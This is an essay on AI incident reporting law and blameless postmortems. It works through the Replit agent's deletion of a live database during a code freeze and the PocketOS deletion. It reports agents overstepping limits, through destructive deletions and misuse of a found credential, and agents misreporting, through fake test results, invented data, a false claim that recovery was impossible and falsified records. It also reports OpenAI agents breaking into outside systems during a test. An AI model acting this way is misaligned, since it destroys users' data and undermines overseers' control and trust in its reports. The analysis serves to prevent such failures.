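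The privilege has not solved underreporting. Hospitals still missed about half of the harm to the Medicare patients whom the inspector general's auditors studied in 2018, 13 years after Congress passed the law. This is not a fair test of the privilege, because staff had failed to recognise much of that harm, and confidentiality can't encourage a nurse to report an infection she doesn't recognise as reportable. The law also can't reassure a nurse who fears prosecution, as RaDonda Vaught's colleagues did, because it only protects the analysis.

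### England's safe space

In England, the law protects what people tell HSSIB, the national safety investigator, which became an independent statutory body in October 2023. HSSIB can enter NHS premises, take documents and require people to answer questions, and obstructing it is a crime. In return, it offers witnesses a "safe space", meaning it must not give their accounts to their employers, professional regulators or the police, except in limited circumstances such as a serious and continuing risk to patients. Anyone else who wants the material, including a coroner investigating a death, must persuade the High Court that the interests of justice outweigh the damage to future investigations.

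HSSIB publishes its findings, so the protection does not keep lessons from the public. Its reports do not assign blame, and courts cannot normally use them to decide who is liable. The hospital's own records remain as available as they were before the investigation.

This arrangement addresses the fear of prosecution better than a manager's promise of kindness would, but its future is uncertain. In July 2025 Penny Dash, the chair of NHS England, completed a government-commissioned review of the bodies responsible for patient safety. She found that too many bodies were making too many recommendations, and proposed moving HSSIB's work into a separate branch of the hospital inspector, the Care Quality Commission (CQC). The government accepted her recommendations. Parliament created HSSIB by statute, so abolishing it as a separate body requires legislation.

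Dash's case was reasonable, because a hospital that receives recommendations from a dozen bodies may act on none of them, and a regulator is better placed than an investigator to insist on action. But the CQC can also prosecute hospitals, so staff may be as wary of talking to it as pilots were of reporting to the FAA. A legal separation between investigators and the rest of the CQC might give witnesses the same formal protection, but nurses would have to trust it.

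### California's threshold

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law covers four kinds of event:

- Somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
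- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke the deception do not count.

Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reports that the statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm. The law therefore excludes most near misses by design.

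Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told legislators on 10 August 2026 that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody died or was injured, and nobody estimated the damage at close to $1 billion. The office added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

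The fourth category makes this less clear. KQED reads the law as excluding OpenAI's kind of evaluation, but the exclusion applies to tests designed to provoke deception, and ExploitGym was a test of hacking. METR reported 16 days after Snow spoke that agents had falsified some of their records. The state would still have had to show that the deception revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which OpenAI could have disputed. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could make the same argument about almost any incident that hurt nobody.

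The state would not learn much even from a reportable incident. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, the reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A company could give all of this in a paragraph, and it does not have to explain the cause or say what it will change. It has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger.

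The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the emergency office must publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. Few companies build these models, so a summary detailed enough to be useful might identify the company, and removing enough detail to prevent that might leave other companies with nothing to learn from. The law does not withhold reports from the attorney general, who enforces it and can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. NASA, by contrast, withholds a pilot's identity from the regulator and publishes what happened.

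SB 53 also protects some employees who raise concerns, but legislators removed contractors from that protection. A testing partner's staff might have been the first to notice a problem like the open internet connection in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, which Anthropic attributed partly to a misunderstanding with that partner.

California may tighten the law. OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen it in August, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that the attack would have been covered by SB 1047, his broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53's general approach, which lets companies design their own safety practices while the state checks their claims.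 They argue that this approach will produce evidence for better rules later, but that California still needs to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee responsible, said it was "unclear to date" whether any company was complying.

### New York, Europe and Washington

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) notes that the duty also applies when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. This would stop a company from waiting until its own investigation had removed every doubt. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

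A shorter deadline would not help with an incident that the law doesn't cover. New York's lawmakers rewrote the act largely to match California's language, so an attack that injures nobody could fall outside both laws. The amended act's threshold is $500 million in annual revenue, and for a company above it, a $1 million fine is small compared with the possible cost of a lawsuit.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, according to GovAI, so Europe's rules may have worked better here than California's. But the EU rules do not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with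 one another.

The October federal guidance asks American developers to notify the government about control incidents, but it is voluntary. Some proposals in Congress would make notification mandatory. One of them, the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action*, 2026). A regulator with that power needs information quickly, but the risk of a shutdown would give companies a strong reason to describe their incidents as mildly as possible.

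Under these laws, information goes mostly to governments, not to the people affected. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the Australian government's social services agency. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this in August. Australia's prime minister said that the company notified his government only on 10 September, by writing to a general email inbox. Even if OpenAI had promptly reported the breach to California's emergency office, that report would not have gone to Services Australia.

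### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026 GovAI proposed seven changes to the American state laws and the EU's rules. The table gives examples of how these changes would apply to failures from the same year.

| Recommendation | Example of what it could change |
|---|---|
| Make companies report near misses | An engineer finds that a supposedly sealed test machine can reach the internet, and the company reports it before an agent uses the connection |
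| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | OpenAI has to report the Hugging Face attack although it happened during a test |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events | Outside investigators no longer depend on OpenAI's invitation |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face traces its attackers to OpenAI without waiting for OpenAI to work it out |
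| Specify which data developers must preserve | A transcript survives long enough for somebody to discover a break-in seven months later |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | OpenAI can explain its responders' decisions at less legal risk |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Somebody outside OpenAI confirms that its new controls work |

Covering tests and internal use is the easiest change to defend. A break-in harms its victim just as much if the agent was taking a test, and companies often run their most capable models internally before releasing them.

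Compulsory reporting is harder to design for near misses, because a company that runs agents millions of times could send the state thousands of trivial reports, which is how England's national system came to hold hundreds of thousands of reports about falls. A narrower rule would make companies report near misses only when an agent defeated a barrier meant to contain it or a barrier turned out to be missing. They could send the rest to a voluntary channel.

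The public can report incidents that companies miss. California's emergency office accepts reports from anyone, and *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduced a system that would send one person's report to every organisation that needs it. When the system launched in July, only a few organisations had agreed to receive the reports. Such reports would be more useful if agents were easier to identify, because a website owner who sees strange traffic often does not know whom to contact.

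### The industry's reporting scheme

In August 2026 a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that members would disclose cases in which an AI system entered another organisation's systems without authorisation or exposed confidential information. They would also disclose cases in which an agent kept probing a live system after its operator suspected it had no permission. Members would have to report an incident even if the model thought it was in a simulation, as Anthropic's models had appeared to.

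Wei and Heim's framework has seven dimensions, which are useful for comparing SAFE with SB 53.

| Dimension | SB 53 | SAFE proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Evidence for the state, with penalties for breaking the law | Learning across the industry |
| Who reports, and to whom | Developers and the public, to a state office | Member organisations, to a body independent of any one company |
| Type of incident | Safety | Mainly security |
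| How far the danger must go | Usually death, injury or catastrophe | Unauthorised access, exposed data and certain near misses |
| Enforcement | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Confidential from the public | Confidential at first |
| What happens afterwards | State review and an annual summary | Joint analysis, recommended controls and public findings where appropriate |

SAFE would collect much better evidence than California does. Members would preserve the agent's instructions, actions, tool calls and permissions. They would notify affected organisations as soon as possible, file a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days when appropriate, and give an update on repairs within 90 days. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) adds that reviews would cover human operations and monitoring as well as models, so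 a review could in principle examine decisions like the one OpenAI's responders made on 27 June.

The sponsors modelled SAFE on NASA's aviation reporting system but left out the protection that gives pilots a reason to use it. TinyFish, an AI company, points out that regulators and affected parties would keep their legal rights, so somebody suing a member could demand the evidence that SAFE had asked the member to preserve. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. Security teams often share information about outside attackers, but it is less clear that they will share evidence as readily when the attacker was their own company's agent.

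TinyFish's criticism is right about incentives but doesn't justify hiding the logs. A company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence anyway, and the victim of a break-in should be able to see what the agent did. A SAFE member takes a greater risk when it writes afterwards about why its staff allowed the incident. The Patient Safety Act treats original records and later analysis separately, and a law for AI could do the same.

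In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, raises a different objection, that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. He once flew into controlled airspace without clearance, after another radio call drowned out part of his instructions, and reported it to NASA because the agency was a public body with no stake in the outcome. Under SAFE, governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers", and companies close to the leading AI markets would shape which incidents count. Accascina wants reports to stay confidential and lessons to be public by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions that the company involved does not control.

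A reader, Justin Philip Flores, replied that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft whether or not the pilot reports a mistake, while the public often learns about an AI agent's escape only when its developer chooses to disclose it. A company that doesn't expect to be caught has less reason to report in exchange for leniency. A safe harbour for AI companies would therefore work better alongside inspections, searches by outsiders and ways for victims to identify an agent.

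### Review boards

President Biden's administration launched the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to review cyberattacks, with members from government and industry. The board had no subpoena power, but in its 2024 report on Chinese hackers who had stolen officials' emails through Microsoft's cloud service, it blamed a series of avoidable errors and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. METR had agreed not to pursue this kind of finding about management at OpenAI.

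In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies. An executive order had created the board, so the administration could dismiss them without asking Congress.

A bill that Senator Ed Markey introduced in September 2026 would give a new board, the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, a stronger legal basis. Johnson reports that the president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms, with at most three from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses, employ its own engineers and examine near misses, but it would not assign legal fault.

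The board would review attacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. Lawyers could argue over whether Hugging Face qualifies. The false murder tip to the Philadelphia police probably would not qualify, because no agent hacked anything. A promise not to assign fault would not by itself stop a prosecutor from using what witnesses told the board. Congress would need to add a protection like HSSIB's safe space to get candid answers from OpenAI's responders.

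Members of both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The earlier board did not survive a change of administration, but support from both parties could help this one do so. Outside experts have also asked for a new federal investigative agency (Common Dreams, 2026, *'Urgency Is Real'*).

An investigative board would complement the reporting laws. It could examine only a few incidents a year, and it would need reports to choose which ones.

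### Safe harbours and victims

A safe harbour is a legal promise, within stated limits, not to use a candid report to punish whoever made it. Lawmakers could offer AI companies a narrow version that protects the report or a broad one that excuses the incident. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protection from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme, along with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Under the narrow version, Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI for the damage, but could not use OpenAI's candid report to the scheme as evidence.

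Applying the broad version to companies would be a mistake. A company may save time and money by testing agents without proper barriers, whereas a pilot gains nothing from mishearing an instruction. If reporting an attack freed a company from paying for it, companies would have less reason to build the barriers. Even the FAA's waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. There is a better case for protecting an individual engineer from dismissal or a fine after an honest mistake, since the engineer gains little from the risk and often knows the most about it.

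Victims' right to know can coexist with the narrow version if the law protects explanations but not facts. American air accident investigations work roughly this way. People who sue an airline cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause, but they can use factual evidence from the investigation. Since 2014, English hospitals have had a duty of candour, which requires them to tell patients about serious safety incidents, give a truthful account of the known facts and apologise. HSSIB's safe space does not remove that duty.

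For the Hugging Face attack, the facts would include which servers the agents entered, what they downloaded, which credentials they used, and the alerts OpenAI received on 27 June and 5 July. Hugging Face should get all of these. A responder's explanation to investigators of why the test had seemed safe to continue would be confidential.

Hugging Face would lose the use of that explanation, which might be the best evidence that OpenAI had been negligent. It could still question the responder in court, but the answers would probably be more guarded. This loss is acceptable only if the responder would have spoken less freely without protection. The FAA's early experience suggests that protection makes pilots more open, but nobody has tested this on AI engineers. GovAI's proposal to trial safe harbours is therefore more sensible than adopting them everywhere at once.

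The pilot scheme could make prompt notice to victims a condition of protection, much as the FAA's waiver depends on the pilot filing a report within ten days. A company that told Services Australia about a breach within a few days of discovering it would qualify, but one that waited weeks and then wrote to a general inbox would not.

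## A case review worked through on the Replit database deletion

Companies can review their agents' failures without waiting for lawmakers to agree on a safe harbour. After an outage, many software firms already write a blameless postmortem, which describes causes and remedies without blaming individuals. In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database, and enough is publicly known about the incident to try a full review.

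### The blameless postmortem

Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes how the company reviews its outages. After an outage, engineers write down what happened, whom it affected, what they did about it, why it happened and what they will change. Medrano Llama (2022) reproduces Google's sample postmortem, in which a search engine for Shakespeare's works fails for 66 minutes after somebody discovers a new sonnet. The estimated loss is 1.21 billion queries, and the cause is heavy traffic combined with a fault that appeared when searches failed.

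At a hospital conference, usually held on a regular date, people discuss cases that somebody has picked. Google's teams agree in advance which events need a postmortem, such as an outage beyond a certain length or "data loss of any kind", and anyone with a stake in an event can ask for one. This leaves less room for choosing cases that are comfortable to discuss. Senior engineers check whether the draft's analysis of causes is deep enough and its repairs have the right priority. The team then discusses the postmortem at a review session and stores it where colleagues can find it.

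The writers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. Google sometimes rewards people as well as sparing them punishment. One engineer whose release brought down a critical service for four minutes received two bonuses from colleagues and applause from thousands of staff because he reversed the release at once. In reviews of agent failures, the assumption of good intentions should cover only the people. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a similar benefit of the doubt in an account from July 2026, part of which it later withdrew.

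Google traces blameless culture to aviation and health care, which gives health care too much credit. It also says the practice makes systems more reliable, but its evidence is its own experience, without a comparison. Postmortems often stay inside the company that wrote them. Google shares its own as widely as it can among its staff, but that doesn't help another company with the same fault.

### What happened to Lemkin's database

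Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. In July 2025 he was building an app on Replit by "vibe coding", describing software in ordinary language and letting an agent write it. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The timeline comes from his posts, quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) and Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, and from a statement by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, which NDTV reproduces.

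| Date in 2025 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 12 July | Lemkin describes a promising first prototype | His blog |
| 17 or 18 July | The agent deletes the live database during the freeze | Lemkin's posts and the agent's messages; Masad confirmed the deletion |
| 18 July | Lemkin makes the deletion public | His posts |
| By 19 July | Lemkin restores the data, although the agent had told him this was impossible | His posts |
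| 20 July | The agent breaks another freeze | Lemkin's word only |
| 20 July | Masad calls the deletion "unacceptable" and promises a refund and a postmortem | His public statement |

The date of the deletion is uncertain. On 18 July Lemkin wrote that it had happened at the end of "yesterday", but The Register dates a day of false reports from the agent to 18 July and places the deletion after them. The database held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. The Stack doubts that "production", the industry's word for a live system, was the right term for a hastily built pet project. If the app was only a pet project, the deletion probably did less harm, but Replit's agent could have done the same to a busier app.

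Larger gaps concern the cause. The Stack points out that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Masad said the postmortem would "determine exactly what happened", but Replit does not appear to have published one. Outsiders therefore don't know:

- which command deleted the data, and whether Replit's software asked anyone to confirm it;
- how Lemkin had worded the freeze, and whether the model could still see those words after a very long session;
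- why the agent's database queries had been returning nothing.

The last gap matters because the agent gave the empty results as its reason. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, Lemkin asked the agent whether it had wiped the whole database without permission during a freeze. The agent agreed, wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and rated the severity of its behaviour at 95 out of 100. This is weak evidence, because Lemkin's question already contained most of the answer and a model can produce a plausible story about itself on request. The empty results are easier to check. If the log showed queries failing before the destructive command, an earlier command or a faulty connection might have started the trouble.

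SaaStr says that the agent also tried to conceal the deletion. Lemkin had complained of invented data and false test reports, but the clearest falsehood about the deletion itself was the agent's claim that he could not recover the data. Fortune (2025) notes that the agent may not have known about the recovery options. SaaStr's own list of causes supports this innocent explanation, since it includes the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation.

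### Contributing factors

Replit confirmed, in an announcement of its later changes quoted by PulseAugur, that its apps had "used a single database for both development and live customer data". An agent experimenting with an unfinished feature was therefore working on real records. Lemkin had assumed that development and live data were separate. According to a summary of Thom's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, the shared database made changes simpler but created risks when users deployed their apps.

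Replit knew about the hazard. In the spring of 2025, it announced that it was introducing separate databases and other protections against accidental damage. A review should ask what delayed the change, who allowed the existing arrangement to continue in the meantime, and whether customers had already reported near misses. Other companies could learn more from those answers than from the agent's apology.

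No technical control enforced the freeze. Lemkin told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make changes, but the agent could still make them. Replit also lacked a mode in which he could discuss plans without letting the agent act on them.

Lemkin contributed too, by carrying on after he had seen the agent ignore freezes and invent data. The Stack also criticises him for believing the agent about recovery when Replit's introductory guide explained how to reverse database changes. But Replit advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding" and promoted its service to people who could not program. Most such customers would probably have believed the agent too, so Lemkin passes the substitution test on that point. His decision to continue after the warnings is harder to excuse, though a customer cannot make a freeze work if the product does not enforce it.

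The agent's ignorance of the recovery tools did not cause the deletion, but it could have made a brief loss permanent, so it belongs in a separate column.

"The agent panicked" would fail RCA2's rules for a causal statement, because it names an error without giving a cause for it. A better statement is:

Replit kept development and live data in one database and let the agent change it, so a mistake by the agent during development was more likely to delete live records.

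This holds whatever the log shows about the empty queries. It also applies to users who never declared a freeze.

### Three remedies, and what Replit did

The table lists one proposed remedy for each level of the action hierarchy. The deadlines run from the day of the review. In a real review, the owner column would contain a person's name.

| Strength | Remedy | Owner | Deadline | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
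| Weaker | Tell the agent to stop and ask when a query returns something unexpected | Lead engineer for the agent | 7 days | Stage the situation 300 times in a copy of the app; the agent never runs a destructive command |
| Intermediate | Require a person to approve any large deletion, on a screen showing how many live records would go | Product manager for databases | 30 days | In a trial with 20 ordinary users, at least 18 refuse a deletion they did not ask for |
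| Stronger | Keep live data in a separate database that the agent has no credential to change | Head of infrastructure | 7 days for new apps, 90 for existing ones | Every week, try to alter live test data from an agent's session in each type of app; no attempt succeeds |

The first measure is an instruction, which can't guarantee much. Even after 300 runs without a failure, the company could be only 95% confident that the agent fails less than 1% of the time, and a failure rate just under 1% would be intolerable on a service with many users. The approval screen works only if people read it. Only the separate database would have protected Lemkin if the agent had ignored its instructions and he had approved the action without reading the screen.

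Replit quickly adopted the strong remedy. Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), a digest of Replit's blog, dates the launch of separate databases for new apps to 21 July, one day after Masad's statement. Existing apps were to get them automatically later. Replit's *August 1, 2025* (2025), a list of product changes, says that the agent could now consult the company's documentation and that a new screen made the two databases easier to tell apart. Replit later introduced Plan Mode, which lets users discuss an app without the agent changing its code.

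Replit now says the agent cannot modify the production database and can read only a copy of it. When a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a copy and waits for approval. This process resembles the intermediate remedy and has the same weakness, since a user who renames a column and overlooks the request to confirm the new name can still lose the column's data.

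The weekly test would have helped find exceptions. Under Replit's older system, a user who copied an app also copied its database connection, so the original, the copy and their published versions all shared one database. An agent working on the copy could presumably have damaged the original's live data. Replit shut down these shared databases only on 8 June 2026, nearly eleven months after Masad said the new separation would prevent such deletions "categorically".

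Users can also undo a strong remedy. In the Replit forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one customer called the separation "a little annoying" and asked how to go back. Others suggested connecting the live app to the development database, which would recreate the hazard. Replit could count how many apps do this and warn their owners.

Freezes are the main problem left to solve. SaaStr objected that a planning mode would not enforce one, since the user has to stay in that mode. The danger is smaller now that the agent cannot alter live data and Replit saves the development database's contents at each checkpoint. But a customer who orders a freeze should still have a switch that removes the agent's permission to write.

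### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent sent a single command to Railway, which hosted the data. The command deleted the database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds.

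The deletion probably happened on Friday 24 April 2026. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives the date as Friday 25 April, but the 25th was a Saturday. Crane posted his account that Saturday and wrote that the deletion had happened "yesterday afternoon".

The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it hit a credential mismatch, according to Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* explains that the agent used an access token it had found, which PocketOS had not realised could authorise such a deletion. The Verge also warns that part of the story comes from the agent's description of itself. Railway's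 chief executive helped recover the data, but PocketOS needed 30 hours to restore its business.

The three remedies for Replit would not have been equally effective here. Crane, who posts as lifeof_jer, reported that the agent afterwards listed the safety rules it had broken, so written rules were already in place. Requiring a person to approve the deletion before Railway carried it out would probably have stopped it. PocketOS already had a separate test environment, so copying Replit's main change would have achieved nothing. PocketOS lacked the second half of the strong remedy, which denies the agent any credential that can change live data.

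So the lesson had to be worded broadly enough, as well as reach the right people. "Separate your databases" is too narrow, while "An agent doing test work must have no way to delete live data or its backups" would have covered both companies. This broader lesson can easily be lost from the public record. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-written summary, attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting a routine task. A reader might conclude from this that the remedy is a more capable model.

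Nobody has shown whether PocketOS, Cursor or Railway had studied the Replit case, but they almost certainly had the opportunity, since the international press had covered it. Anthropic was connected to both cases, because Lemkin's agent also ran on its models, according to The Stack. Replit's public response was mostly about its own product, and no organisation was responsible for using the case to warn every firm that gives agents access to live data. Hospitals had the same problem with fluorouracil overdoses, even after ISMP Canada published its analysis.

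Similar failures continued. According to Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026), Claude Opus 5 mistook a live system for a test system in July 2026 and destroyed a database, and backups saved only part of the data. Landymore's *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (2026) describes an agent that reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality show in October. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* says the agent had access to the production server. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. Cyera sells protection against such damage. Its count is also not a rate, so it cannot show whether agents are becoming more or less careful.

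### A standing meeting

A company that sells or runs agents could combine Google's written postmortem with the hospital's regular meeting. An engineer would circulate the draft postmortem two days before each meeting. The meeting would last an hour each week and start with overdue actions from earlier cases, so that they aren't forgotten. Any deletion of live data that no user had requested would automatically qualify for review.

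The company's review of Lemkin's case would need the engineer responsible for the agent, whoever set its database permissions, the support worker who dealt with Lemkin, and someone who had read the logs before reading the agent's explanation. Lemkin could join for the first part to say what he had typed and what he thought a freeze would do. If another company supplied the model, one of that company's engineers should also attend. A senior manager would accept or reject each proposed action, give reasons, and answer questions about management's decisions, such as the delay in separating the databases.

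The chair of the review should not run the product or decide anyone's pay or promotion, and should report directly to the board. A small firm like PocketOS may have nobody who meets these conditions. It could borrow a chair from another company or take its cases to a review meeting shared with other firms.

**What stays protected.** The company would keep what staff say in the meeting out of appraisals and disciplinary cases. If the group suspected sabotage or recklessness, it would refer the case to a separate process that gathers its own evidence. The chair should tell staff that a court could still demand the notes or question the people who attended, because AI companies have nothing like the privilege that covers American hospitals' safety analyses. Logs, permissions and the agent's transcript would have no special protection, and the company would give affected customers the facts that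 concern them.

Within 30 days the company would publish the timeline, what it still does not know, the contributing factors, the causal statement and the actions with their dates. It would leave out staff names and customers' private data, and withhold details of any security flaw until it had fixed the flaw. Later it would publish the results of the measures, including failures. It should also send the lesson directly to companies with similar arrangements. A warning from Replit to database hosts about agents that can delete data might have reached Railway before April 2026.

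Some companies will refuse to publish this much because of the legal risk. They could still hold the meeting and share a version without names through an industry body, though outsiders would have to trust that the company had left out nothing important.

### The danger of ritual

A sceptic could reply that medicine is a poor model. A hospital may use the same kind of pump for years, so a checklist stays useful long enough to be worth writing. But an AI company may replace its model before a committee has finished discussing what the old one did. If the meeting doesn't suit the work, busy engineers will fill in the template without thinking and then start to skip steps, which will come to seem normal when nothing bad happens. The company would then be worse off than if it held no meeting, because its managers and customers would believe that somebody was checking.

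Medicine offers plenty of support for this worry, such as the French conferences that led to no traceable improvements. The Replit case gives the sceptic another argument, because public embarrassment led to a strong remedy within days, apparently without a published review.

But Lemkin had a large audience and the attention of Replit's chief executive. Most customers have neither, and embarrassment comes only after a public failure. Replit had already identified the remedy in the spring. A regular meeting to follow up on unfinished safety work might have put the remedy in place sooner, though nobody can know.

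The argument about speed is also weaker than it looks. Lemkin's agent used Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, PocketOS's used Opus 4.6, and the July 2026 deletion involved Opus 5, yet each agent could destroy live data. Findings about permissions, backups and approval can stay useful through several models, so the meeting should spend most of its time on them. Findings about a model's behaviour may not hold for the next release, so the company should retest them each time. Retesting is fairly easy with agents, because engineers can stage the empty query or the credential mismatch in a copy of the system and run every new model through it. Google already has new engineers re-enact old outages as training.

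The sceptic is right about fixed procedures. A checklist written for a database deletion will help little when agents begin leaving messages for one another, so the format should specify only what every case needs: a timeline, the unknowns, the conditions behind the failure, and actions with owners and measures. Google asks its teams whether postmortems support their work or create too much drudgery, and an AI company could ask the same.

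The board should also decide in advance what would count as failure for the meeting. After six months, it could check how many actions the owners had completed and measured, and how many were stronger than a new instruction. If fewer than half were complete, or nearly all were instructions, the board should redesign the meeting or end it.
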